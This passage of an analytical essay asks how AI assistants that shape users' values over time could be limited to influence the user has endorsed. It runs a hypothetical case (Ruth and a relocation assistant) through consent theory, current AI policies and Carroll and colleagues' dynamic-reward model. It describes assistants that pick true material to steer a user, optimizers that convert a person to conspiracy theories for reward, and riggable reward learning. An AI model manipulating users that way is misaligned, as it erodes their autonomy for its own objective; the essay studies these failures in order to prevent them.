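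Better prediction would not settle which version of a person should give the endorsement. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that different ways of idealizing a person can produce different values, and that nothing independent of her values determines which way is right. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn her into one too. An idealized version of her who has read the novel would be an egoist who thinks it offers a more compelling vision of life, while one who has not read it may still be an altruist who regards it as brainwashing.

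Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. A designer could choose one without consulting the person's attitudes, and the most natural candidate seems to be giving her all relevant information. But a version of her that knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might prefer intricate patterns of light to a world of happy puppies for reasons it could not explain to her. She would then have to decide whether it had seen something precious or gone wrong. The designer could instead let her idealized attitudes choose the procedure, but this is circular, because he needs a procedure to find out what those attitudes are.

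That leaves her actual attitudes, which may not give a definite answer. Carlsmith adds that relying on them would give her attitudes about procedures unjustified authority over her other values, though the problem may be minor. This criticism applies directly to process endorsement. In the first week Ruth trusted good evidence and loved the theatre. If evidence and experience would end that love, it is not obvious why her trust in evidence should prevail.

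Carlsmith concludes that people cannot simply defer to the selves they would become, and must choose how much authority to give those hypothetical selves. So before anyone can appeal to what a wiser Ruth would endorse, someone must actually judge how to make her wiser. If a developer makes that judgement without her, the endorsement is partly the developer's.

### Asking again along the way

The addiction specialist and Beth both lack a way to correct a process after it has begun to change them. The AI researcher Nora Ammann makes the ability to do so central to her account of legitimate value change. She judges the process by how far the person determined it themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

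Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert but suspects jazz has a value he cannot yet appreciate, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he does. This is aspiration in Callard's sense. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Since the result is the same, any objection to Elsa's change must concern how it happened. She may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her control.

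Finley had no particular view of jazz until a recommender system started suggesting videos about it. Within weeks Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, the company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to stop and reflect. But Finley kept much more control than Elsa did.

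Ruth's case lies somewhere between Daniel's and Finley's. Like Daniel, she asked for the process and had a vague idea of a better life, but a machine chose much of her material, as it did for Finley.

Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account, and it excludes some changes that people might welcome. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. Some worthwhile changes may also require commitment, just as it can be safer to finish crossing a hanging bridge than to stop in the middle. Ammann takes these objections seriously but is wary of abandoning the criterion, because that could allow much worse changes. Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, also warns that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing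 legitimately. An assistant that tried to keep Ruth exactly as it found her would be making the second of these mistakes.

Renewed endorsement adds to Ammann's criterion the requirement that the person continue to accept the process as it unfolds. She needs real opportunities to stop and the ability to use them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that an AI system acting for someone may pursue her stated objective while gradually reducing her capacity to revise it. Weimer's requirement would expose this problem because it is met only if she could recognize a reason to say no, even if she never says it.

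But if the assistant also alters what Ruth will endorse next, she may approve every step in a series of changes that she would have refused as a whole. She would still be able to reverse them, but would gradually stop wanting to.

### Where the endorsing standards came from

Even in the first week, Ruth's standards, including her trust in books and travel, came partly from her parents, her schools and the people she knew. If someone else must have endorsed those influences, we need to ask where that person's standards came from too, and so on without end.

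This regress is a familiar problem in the philosophy of autonomy. In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a person acts autonomously when a higher-order desire, a kind of meta-preference, endorses the desire she acts on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, critics asked what gives the higher-order desire its authority. Either it needs endorsement from a still higher desire, and so on without end, or her autonomy starts with something she never endorsed.

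Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. This may describe how people make decisions, but it offers little protection against a system that can produce the commitment. Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' example, has no reservations about her diet. The standard may also be unfair to people who have good reason to stay ambivalent, such as those who inherit values from conflicting traditions.

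A better reply is to stop requiring standards that have no outside causes. Christman observes that nobody is self-made, and Kanwal and Tran note that some institutions shape preferences on purpose, as in Aristotle's idea of moral education through habit. The standards should instead come from somewhere other than the influence being judged. We accept that a judge's upbringing shaped her, but we expect her not to be in the pay of either party. Ruth's trust in evidence can count in the assistant's favour because the assistant did not create it. She should also be able to question that trust if she learns something surprising about where it came from.

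The reply weakens the longer people live with such systems. A child who has the same AI tutor from the age of six may reach thirty with relevant standards that the tutor all helped to form. It might have taught her to admire open-mindedness and to measure it by her willingness to follow the tutor's suggestions. Standards formed without AI can be suspect too. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes preferences about work, care, risk and obedience. Someone raised to obey may endorse a process because an authority recommends it.

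Ruth's later endorsements were better informed than her first but less independent of the assistant, so an observer gets more evidence from asking her repeatedly than from any single answer.

### Matching the endorsement to the influence

Some AI influence needs little endorsement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes a rubric for recognizing when an AI system has distorted someone's values. The rubric excludes conversations in which the system helps someone articulate values she already held, or corrects a factual mistake and her values adjust naturally. If Ruth had wanted to leave the city only because she had misread the rents, the assistant could have told her so. It would be enough that she had already endorsed being given accurate information, and even if she hadn't, she would have little reason to complain.

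Counterfactual non-resistance suits ordinary recommenders, which make too many small choices for anyone to approve each one. Finley's service could explain its methods to a sample of users and ask how they feel about them. This would partly replace the hypothetical question with an actual one, though other people's answers would not prove that Finley agreed. If a user notices a change and objects to it, her objection should override any estimate of what she would have accepted.

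Endorsement by an idealized self seems useful mainly for restraining powerful systems that have to act when they cannot consult anyone. Even then, Yudkowsky's asymmetry is sensible: a predicted objection should stop the system more easily than a predicted approval should permit it to act. An assistant that can talk to Ruth has little excuse for relying on a prediction of what her idealized self would endorse.

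Some people may want a system to hold them to an earlier decision, like a smoker who asks an app to block her cigarette orders for a week. Advance endorsement should carry weight in such cases, especially if the commitment is short and she understands it well. But blocking her orders is much less intrusive than continuing to influence her thinking after she has said stop.

Tutors, companions and assistants that influence someone over months need that person's endorsement before they begin and again as they continue. The advance endorsement gives her earlier standards some authority, and the renewals let her use what she has learned. The system should treat a request to stop as decisive, and be more careful about accepting permission to go further from someone who has changed. Ruth's assistant had her approval at the start, but in four months it never asked whether she wanted to continue.

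## Describing the process precisely enough to endorse it

Suppose that in the sixth week Ruth's assistant sent her an essay, all of it true, by a nurse who had left the city for a fishing town, and Ruth read it. "Reading a true article" accurately describes what she did, and in the first week she would have endorsed that without hesitation. She would probably also have endorsed "reading a true article that a system chose", since she had asked for help choosing articles. But suppose the assistant picked this essay out of four hundred because earlier readers with tastes like hers had become more eager to move after reading it. Then "reading a true article that a system chose because it would make me want to move" is just as accurate, and she might well have refused that.

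All these descriptions fit the same twenty minutes at Ruth's kitchen table, so we can't say whether she endorsed what happened until we say how to describe it. Mentioning the assistant's reason puts her reading in a bad light, but it also lets us infer what she would have received in other circumstances. If the nurse's essay had made readers like Ruth keener to stay, this assistant would have left it out, whereas an assistant that chose by quality would have sent it anyway.

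Adding detail does not always help. A complete description of the four months would include that Ruth cares less about the theatre by the end. Asking her to endorse that description would mean asking her to endorse the outcome, which she could not do. A workable description leaves out what she will come to want but includes how the assistant will choose, which its developer can settle in advance.

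### The generality problem

A version of this difficulty is well known in the philosophy of knowledge. Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) ask which process that is. In their example, Smith, who knows her trees, sees a maple through a window on a sunny afternoon. Her belief that a maple is there is plainly justified. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and those events belong to countless types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and judging that a tree is a maple from its distinctive look is more so. Identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally unreliable, but Smith did that too, because a window is a transparent solid obstruction.

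Conee and Feldman set three conditions for any solution. It must follow a general rule, because otherwise a theorist could decide whether each belief was justified and then pick a process type to match. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then looking at the winners to find out which type was suitable. The rule must also give sensible verdicts, and it must describe the process without using the notion it is supposed to explain. For example, "belief based on adequate evidence" would give sensible verdicts, but only because someone had already judged the evidence adequate.

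A developer who wants to rely on Ruth's endorsement faces similar demands. If the developer picks its description of the process after seeing how she turned out, it can always find one that she would have accepted. A phrase such as "influence by legitimate means" does not describe a process, since someone must already have decided which means are legitimate. Ruth's request for "good arguments" has the same flaw.

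Ordinary categories are usually too broad to solve the problem. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not believing that it has an exact number of leaves. "Travel" is just as broad. It covers both a month of wandering alone and a tour that a sect runs for possible recruits, and Ruth relied on the good record of the whole category. Conee and Feldman also consider scientific categories and categories that vary with context, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". An overview on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, treats the question as still open.

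Process endorsement has an advantage over reliabilism here, because reliabilists need a rule that picks out the right type of process for every belief, including beliefs nobody has thought about. A developer can ask Ruth which features of the process matter to her, and her answer does not have to match any natural division among processes. For example, she might care whether the assistant earns money when she moves, but not whether it searches in English or French. However, she cannot think of every feature, so she will leave some out.

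### What an agreement covers

Philosophers of consent discuss such gaps as questions of scope. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Dougherty defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions it permits. He is writing about permission, but endorsement of a process also covers some ways of carrying it out and not others.

Dougherty's earlier paper *Sex, Lies, and Consent* gives a strict account of the scope of consent. He imagines that Aisha wants to leave her dog in his flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he comes home to find a Chihuahua. His agreement to let in a dog did not cover this one. He argues that people give up only the rights they intend to give up, and that their intentions have limits they never state. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she never thinks about rabies. On this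 account, an act falls outside a person's consent if it has any feature that would have made her object had she known about it.

This rules out an assistant that secretly chose essays to make Ruth move, which seems right, but it would also rule out almost any process with an unforeseen result. In the first week, a description of the person she became would have dismayed Ruth, so every essay that led there had a feature she would have objected to.

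Hallie Liberto argues in *Intention and sexual consent* (2017) that people can consent to a gamble. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, quote her example of a woman who has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy. She becomes pregnant, and would have refused if she had known this would happen, but she still consented to the sex. Ruth took a similar gamble on what she would come to want, but that does not mean she accepted every risk. Someone who bets on dice accepts an unlucky throw but not a loaded die, and Ruth had no reason to think she was betting on whether the assistant would try to move her to the coast.

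Tilton and Ichikawa reject the strict account because it makes a violation depend on private aversions nobody has mentioned. Under that account, if Ruth would have refused to read anything by a supporter of a party she despises, an assistant could break the agreement by sending her the nurse's essay without checking how the nurse votes. They propose asking instead what the person agreed to. A householder who lets visitors in to inspect the windows has not agreed to let them in through the door in the middle of the night. The law makes a related distinction. Someone tricked into signing a contract by a lie about her bank knows what she is signing, whereas someone who thinks the contract is a Christmas card does not. If the assistant lied about rents to get Ruth to read on, that would be like the lie about the bank. If it told her she was getting a balanced survey but sent her a campaign for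 the coast, that would be closer to the Christmas card.

On Tilton and Ichikawa's account, social convention fills in whatever a person leaves unsaid. But few people have had an assistant choose their reading for four months, so there may be no settled convention about what agreeing to this covers. Developers might also shape the convention by making a practice common. But Dougherty argues that a type of fraud does not become consensual when it becomes widespread and people learn to expect it. Tilton and Ichikawa also hold that convention depends on what people accept and punish, not only on how common a practice is.

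Dougherty's later book puts more weight on evidence than on private intentions. Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that consent covers an act only if the evidence sufficiently supports reading the person as intending to allow it. That evidence includes whatever the other party has a duty to gather. Woodard imagines lending a friend her summer home. To decide whether she may bring her dog, the friend can consider custom and what she knows about Woodard, or she can ask. Ruth's assistant could also have asked, "May I choose essays by how much they make you want to move?" Ruth would probably have said no, so the assistant cannot excuse itself by pointing out that her request was vague.

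Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty's principle makes consent depend too much on what the other party knows. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor may not have enough evidence that the patient understood. Suppose the doctor then studies how the patient speaks and becomes confident that he did understand. Under Dougherty's principle, the biopsy only then falls within the patient's consent, although the patient has done nothing new. Ichikawa prefers to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. On this view, an assistant could guess Ruth's wishes correctly and still treat her carelessly by not asking.

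Woodard's complaint is more practical. Applying Dougherty's principle requires judgements about custom, context, the stakes and what each party must reasonably accept, and people in a dispute are likely to disagree about these. This is a good reason to write the description down beforehand.

This is also a reason to distinguish endorsement from consent. Woodard describes a host who says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The guest's dog is a Labrador, but the host has still consented to it. This seems right for consent, because other people have to be able to rely on it. Endorsement should cover only what the person had in mind, so Ruth's words may have permitted methods that she never endorsed.

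### Evidence, argument and experience

Ruth asked for arguments and experiences, and the assistant also sent her figures. Each kind of material can change her in a different way, so a description needs to cover different things for each.

Evidence is information about the world, such as the average rent in a coastal town. She can check the figure against its source, and if it turns out to be wrong, she can discard it along with any plan that rested only on it. If she planned to leave only because she thought her rent was high, she should drop the plan when she learns that her rent is normal. But she cannot tell from the figure what the assistant left out, and a selection of true facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. So a description most needs to cover how the assistant selects the evidence.

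An argument gives Ruth premises and a step to a conclusion. For instance, the assistant might argue that she moved to the city for her career, that her career no longer depends on the city, and that she therefore has no reason to stay. She can find the flaw without looking anything up, because people can acquire new reasons to stay in a place. But she cannot tell whether the assistant knew a better argument for staying and held it back. Arguments are also harder to discard than figures. Even if she rejects this one, she may have come to see her evenings at the theatre as a leftover from an earlier stage of life because of it, and she may enjoy them less.

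Experience is the hardest to check and to undo. Ruth learns what a fortnight in the coastal town is like by spending one there, and by Paul's argument she could not fully know this beforehand. Afterwards she can ask residents whether the weather and the company were typical, but by then the stay has affected her. She may learn that it was unrepresentative and still miss the sea. A correction cannot remove a taste or a friendship the way it can remove a mistaken belief about rents. A description of an experience should therefore cover how long and how intense it will be, and how easily she can return to her old life.

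Real material is often mixed. The nurse's essay contains facts about wages, an argument about what work is for, and an account of mornings by the harbour vivid enough to affect a reader a little as an experience would. If the assistant listed the essay only as evidence, it would understate the essay's influence. It would be safer to describe mixed material by the part Ruth would find hardest to set aside.

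### How existing rules describe acceptable influence

Companies and lawmakers have to describe acceptable influence for people they will never meet. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, commits OpenAI to preventing their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In a summary of the document, OpenAI says its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

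The rule about agendas is more useful to Ruth because it concerns the assistant's reason for choosing an essay. It excludes an assistant that sends the nurse's essay to get her to move. The term "manipulation" is less useful to her unless someone explains which methods count. Even the rule about agendas leaves a difficult case. An assistant that has learned from users' ratings might favour essays that please Ruth, and those might be about the sea. It would then steer her towards the coast although nobody had wanted that. OpenAI notes that users and developers can override most of the guidelines in the spec, so Ruth would also need to know what instructions the company behind her assistant had added.

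Anthropic takes a different approach with its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* mostly favours good values and judgement over strict rules, though it grants that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It prefers clear rules where mistakes would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would reward attempts at manipulation. Months of personal influence arguably call for rules, because if the assistant's judgement gradually went wrong, Ruth's standards might change along with it, and she would be badly placed to notice. A promise of good judgement also gives her little to assess in the first week.

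Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems based on both their techniques and the effects. The prohibition covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

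The Act would probably not cover what happened to Ruth, even if her assistant had chosen every essay to get her to move. Lawyers could argue over whether choosing among true essays is a manipulative technique, but it is hard to call a contented move to the seaside significant harm. The article also concerns decisions and behaviour, whereas Ruth's loss of interest in the theatre is a change in her values that need not involve a decision. These limits are reasonable, because a law that carries penalties should not punish every recommendation that changes somebody's tastes. But they allow an assistant to obey the law and still do something its user never endorsed.

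*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers another source of defaults. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Such a standard could supply the convention that Tilton and Ichikawa's account needs. For example, if everyone understood that a research assistant chooses material as a librarian would, Ruth would not have to say so.

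Users' own wishes can help fill in such a standard. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from PRISM, an older survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries wrote instructions for an AI model. Of these, 265 people (18%) opposed AI that influences users, while only 12 wanted it. Some objectors wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", and others wanted it to be impartial.

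The 18% also includes complaints about biased models, so it is not a clean measure of opposition to influence. It also doesn't show that everyone else is content to be influenced, because the survey question did not mention influence, the answers averaged 40 words, and more than 1,200 people said nothing about influence either way. The answers suggest that a developer should not treat silence as permission to influence people.

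They also show that a phrase like "good evidence" can mean different things. About half the respondents (49%) asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert consensus and others wanted to hear all sides. A few wanted unpopular views included. Ruth could receive quite different essays under each standard. Respondents often attached conditions, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user", which suggests that a good description should have defaults that a person can change.

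### A description Ruth could endorse

The table gives a description that Ruth and her assistant might have agreed on in the first week.

| Part | What Ruth endorses |
|---|---|
| Channel | Published essays and official figures; conversations with real people who moved away, came back or never left; one visit of up to two weeks. |
| Selection rule | The assistant chooses by accuracy and by relevance to questions that Ruth has written down. It includes the best case it can find for staying and for leaving. It does not use predictions of which items will make her want to move, or keep her reading. |
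| The system's objective | To help Ruth understand her options well enough to answer her questions. It gains nothing if she moves, stays, praises it or uses it for longer. |
| Duration | Four months, with no more than five items a week and an end date that the assistant cannot change. |
| Exit | Ruth can stop at any time without giving a reason. Each month the assistant sends nothing for a week and then asks whether she wants to continue. |
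| Excluded results | The assistant stops and tells Ruth if she has lost touch with close friends, spent more than an agreed sum, or lost interest in anything on a list she made at the start. |

Under this description, the assistant may send the nurse's essay if it is one of the best accounts of leaving the city for a small town, but it may not choose the essay on the grounds that readers like Ruth found it moving. The essay is the same whichever reason the assistant had, so Ruth also needs a way to check that the assistant is following the rule.

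Listing excluded results requires some outcome endorsement. Ruth does not have to foresee what she will come to want, but she has to name some losses that she would not accept without another chance to think. If she lists losing interest in the theatre, the assistant must stop when her interest fades so that she can decide whether she minds. If she leaves it off, she accepts the risk of losing that interest. The list should not be so long that the assistant stops whenever any of her tastes changes, because it could not then help her find out whether she wants a different life.

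Ruth might also reasonably want the assistant to take some account of her reactions. If she finds tables of figures unreadable, it should send her something else. But the assistant can also learn from records of which essays she finishes and enjoys which ones make her long for the coast. The description could let the assistant use her reactions to judge whether she understood an item and forbid it to use them to predict whether she will want to move. That rule is easy enough to state, but harder to implement in a system that learns both things from the same records.

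Few people will negotiate six rows of terms before asking a question about rents, and they should not have to. A developer could offer a standard description for each kind of assistant and show users only the terms that differ from it. Ruth's friend ticked a box allowing personalized suggestions. She would at least have known what she was allowing if the box had read "We choose items that we predict will keep you using this service."

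## Turning the endorsement into an objective for an AI system

The description Ruth might have endorsed in the first week would not restrain an optimizer by itself. An engineer would have to build it into the assistant, either by changing what earns a high score or by ruling out some ways of earning one. Comparing these options requires a model in which the assistant's actions can change the person whose ratings produce the score. Carroll and colleagues provide such a model, and some of their examples are small enough to work out by hand.

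### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often model a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each of these transitions. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so the standard model has no obvious way to represent a person whose wants change.

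Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This includes everything in her that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the cognitive states that the person could reach;
- A, the actions available to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ;
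- Rθ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

Because each θ has its own reward function, one version of a person can score a step that another version lives through. For example, Ruth in the first week could give a low score to an evening by the harbour that she would enjoy in the fourth month. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ. The engineer then has to choose whose scores count, and she cannot derive that choice from the mathematics. This is the hard part, because once she has chosen, she can turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, although its states may have to record everything that has happened so far.

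Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in a person's cognitive state θ, along with preferences, because current methods of learning reward functions from people's behaviour cannot separate them reliably. Such a method might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Because θ includes beliefs, Ruth's θ changes if she learns that her rent is normal, even if her preferences stay the same.

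Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline, which is how θ would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the courses her θ could take. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy optimal under it influences her, even as a side effect.

This definition requires an action that counts as doing nothing, but a recommender always has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Ruth's baseline could be four months without help or four months with a search engine, and the assistant might look much more influential against one than the other.

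### Bob's conversion in numbers

Bob's introduction to conspiracy theories is one of the simplest cases in this model. The world has a single state, and Bob has two cognitive states, which we can call ordinary and converted. The system can show him a conspiracy theory, which makes or keeps him converted, or do nothing, which makes or keeps him ordinary. As before, ordinary Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and converted Bob at +100. Carroll and colleagues treat the remaining scores as the same as those in a second, mathematically identical example, so doing nothing is worth 10 to ordinary Bob and −100 to converted Bob.

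Suppose the system maximizes "real-time reward", in which Bob scores each step as he is at that step. If it shows him conspiracy theories for H steps, the first costs 100 and the other H − 1 earn 100 each:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Leaving him alone scores 10H over H steps. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system converts him. It would also convert him over three steps if leaving him alone scored 0.

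A harsher score than −100 might better reflect a man's dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist, but it would have to grow with the length of the interaction. Over 120 daily steps, about as long as Ruth's four months, ordinary Bob would have to score the first exposure at −10,700 to make conversion no better than inaction. Carroll and colleagues object that converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the escalation could continue forever. They add that summing the scores assumes that different selves use a common scale, which Paul and Villiger doubt.

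The engineer could count other scores instead. The table shows the totals over H steps.

| Whose scores count | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories at every step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 10H | 100(H − 2) | Converts him if H is at least 3 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 10H | 100H | Converts him even if H is 1 |
| Bob as he was at the start, if ordinary (initial reward) | 10H | −100H | Leaves him alone |
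| Bob as he was at the start, if already converted (initial reward) | −100H | 100H | Keeps him converted |
| Both Bobs (unambiguous desirability) | 10H and −100H | −100H and 100H | Leaves him alone |

Final reward corresponds to asking people for their approval afterwards. It constrains the system least, because the total leaves out any objections people had before they were influenced.

The initial reward objective protects Bob if he starts out with his ordinary outlook, but if he starts out converted, it rewards the system for keeping him that way. If he drifted back to his ordinary outlook and asked the system to stop, it would ignore the request and convert him again. Periodically relearning his preferences might not help, since converted Bob would ask it to continue.

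Maximizing initial reward also does not always preserve a person's initial preferences. In a case Carroll and colleagues borrow from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An assistant that maximizes his initial scores would still push him into poetry and keep him there.

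Carroll and colleagues propose their own condition, unambiguous desirability. A policy meets it if every reachable version of the person scores the whole policy at least as highly as inaction. If the system shows Bob k conspiracy theories in H steps, ordinary Bob gives the policy a total of 10H − 110k and inaction 10H, so a policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory fails. Converted Bob would hate to be left alone, but his objection has no effect because inaction always meets the condition.

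This gives the right answer for Bob, but it would probably leave Ruth's assistant unable to act. In the first week, she might have scored the next four months below inaction because of what would happen to her love of the theatre. The condition also gives a veto to every version of her that the assistant could produce, including one that only a manipulative assistant would produce. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will be the only permitted policy in many settings, and suggest that this may be a reason to question whether to build the system at all.

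### What the numbers leave out

In the second example, which has the same mathematics, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges at +100, including those that will come when she is tired and doesn't want them.

Many people would protect ordinary Bob from conversion but think the energized Diana has the better view of her own life. Since the two cases have the same actions, transitions and scores, an objective that uses only these treats them alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the model may not be enough to identify the right behaviour, even if there is one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view about changes in people's moral preferences. It holds that an AI system should follow legitimate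 changes and may ignore others, and that telling the two kinds apart requires understanding the mechanism that produced the change.

One could object that the model is incomplete, and that a better one would include whatever makes Diana's case different. Carroll and colleagues reply that engineers will find it very hard to elicit and represent everything that matters. That is a fair general warning, but people can often say whether they endorse a process of influence. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to be pushed, and Bob never asked for anything like conspiracy theories, that difference is relevant and an engineer could record it.

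### Three places to put the endorsement

Carroll and colleagues do not work out how process endorsement would enter their model. The three encodings below extend Bob's case, with some invented numbers, and each attaches the endorsement to a different part of the model.

**Endorsing channels.** The simplest encoding is a list of permitted actions. Suppose Bob endorses true articles and rejects fabricated ones, so the engineer removes fabricated articles from A and leaves the objective unchanged. The system might still be able to convert him by showing him many true reports of government cover-ups and none of the many cases in which a suspected cover-up turned out not to be one. The list permits this because every article he sees is true.

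Changing the name does not change any transition or score. The system still scores 100(H − 2) by converting Bob and 10H by leaving him alone, so it still converts him if it has three steps. His endorsement could even make matters worse, because if he trusted true articles enough to score the first one at 0 instead of −100, converting him would score higher with only two steps.

**Endorsing channels and a selection rule.** The engineer could instead split "show true articles" into two actions. One shows a cover-up report, which converts Bob as before. The other shows a survey of what investigators found across many suspected cover-ups. The survey leaves Bob ordinary, and he scores it at 20. Bob endorses the rule that the system should show the true article that best answers his question, whatever effect it is likely to have on what he wants.

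If Bob asks how often such suspicions prove correct, the rule always selects the survey. The system earns 20H, and it cannot convert him however long it runs, because no permitted policy includes the cover-up reports. The rule does not guarantee that Bob will stay as he is. If he asks about a particular cover-up that happened, a report on it might be the best answer and might change him, which he accepted as a possibility when he endorsed the process.

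Part of this rule is difficult to express as a score. Carroll and colleagues define each objective as a utility over trajectories, which are full records of states, cognitive states and actions. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) likewise notes that a reward can depend on a whole trajectory and represent people's preferences about how things unfold. Such a reward could penalize an assistant for sending Ruth six items in a week or for skipping the monthly silent week. It could also penalize any departure from a precise ranking of articles, since someone could compare the ranking with what the assistant sent.

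But the record would not show why the assistant sent the nurse's essay, so the engineer also has to restrict how the system makes its choices. One of Carroll and colleagues' objectives is a partial precedent. It permits only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been if the system had not acted. That restriction would forbid the change Ruth asked for, but it shows that an engineer can limit which policies are permitted as well as score their results.

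**Endorsing transitions.** In the third encoding, the person endorses or rejects particular moves from one cognitive state to another. Bob rejects the move from ordinary to converted, and the engineer forbids any policy that causes it. This blocks conversion by true articles, false articles or anything else. A fixed penalty would not be enough because, as with the −100, converted Bob's scores would outweigh it over enough steps.

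Carroll and colleagues suggest something close to this when they discuss the limits of their model. The model can currently represent a preference about influence only indirectly, when some version of the person gives the influence a high score. They think that if reward functions could score transitions between reward functions, the model could represent meta-preferences explicitly and so capture legitimacy and personal autonomy more clearly. This would be useful in Ashton and Franklin's mushroom case, where the man who dislikes mushrooms gives them a low score but could give a high score to a transition that would make him like them.

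He and Bob can both do this because they know what the new state would be. Ruth did not know this, so approving her transition in the first week would have required the outcome endorsement she could not give. She also could not have considered every possibility. Even if her cognitive state had only twenty features, each present or absent, there would be more than a million possible states and over a trillion pairs of them.

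Ruth could shorten the task by judging groups of transitions. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. Ruth might let the assistant change her goals freely but ask it to leave her commitments alone. This requires less foresight than listing complete outcomes, but she would still have to decide whether the theatre was a commitment or just a way to spend her evenings. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people partly form their preferences while being asked about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. The wording of the engineer's questions could therefore affect which transitions Ruth approved.

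### Whether the selection rule escapes the dilemma

If the encoded endorsement is coarse, such as a list of permitted channels, an optimizer can use those channels to steer people. If it is detailed enough to identify each acceptable change, the person has to foresee and judge the outcomes, which endorsing a process was supposed to make unnecessary.

A selection rule such as Ruth's "by accuracy and relevance" specifies in detail how the system chooses but leaves open where she ends up. That seems to solve the problem, but the rule protects her only if it also governs the choices that accuracy and relevance do not settle.

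Suppose the survey and the cover-up report answer Bob's question equally well. The rule then permits either, and a system that still maximizes real-time reward will choose the one that yields more. Over three steps, the survey yields 60 and the cover-up reports yield 100, so the system chooses the reports and converts him without breaking the rule. Ties like this would be common among the four hundred essays available to Ruth's assistant, and a vague standard of relevance would produce more of them. The engineer could have the system break ties at random, or she could give it an objective for the choices the rule leaves open, one whose score does not rise when Ruth's wants change.

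Preventing the system from observing the person's cognitive state would not be enough. The policy that converts Bob shows him a cover-up report at every step, whether he is ordinary or converted. If training had already selected that policy because it received the most reward, the system could follow it without knowing anything about Bob at the time. So the engineer must also prevent the expected effect on Bob's wants from influencing the choice of policy during training, a problem for the methods discussed under limits on the system.

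Someone also has to decide what counts as relevant. If the system learned this from Bob's ratings, Bob would rate cover-up reports as highly relevant once converted, so the system could gain by converting him first. Its learning process would then be riggable, meaning that its own actions could shift what it expects to learn. Ruth's questions avoid this because she wrote them before the assistant had influenced her.

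Keeping her to those questions would bring back a milder form of the problem with initial reward. It would limit what she can learn about, whereas initial reward would go further and judge everything she learned by what she wanted at the start. In the third month, for example, she might want to know how people in a small town spend their winter evenings, which isn't on the list. Letting her add that question seems reasonable, though an essay the assistant sent in the second month may have given her the idea.

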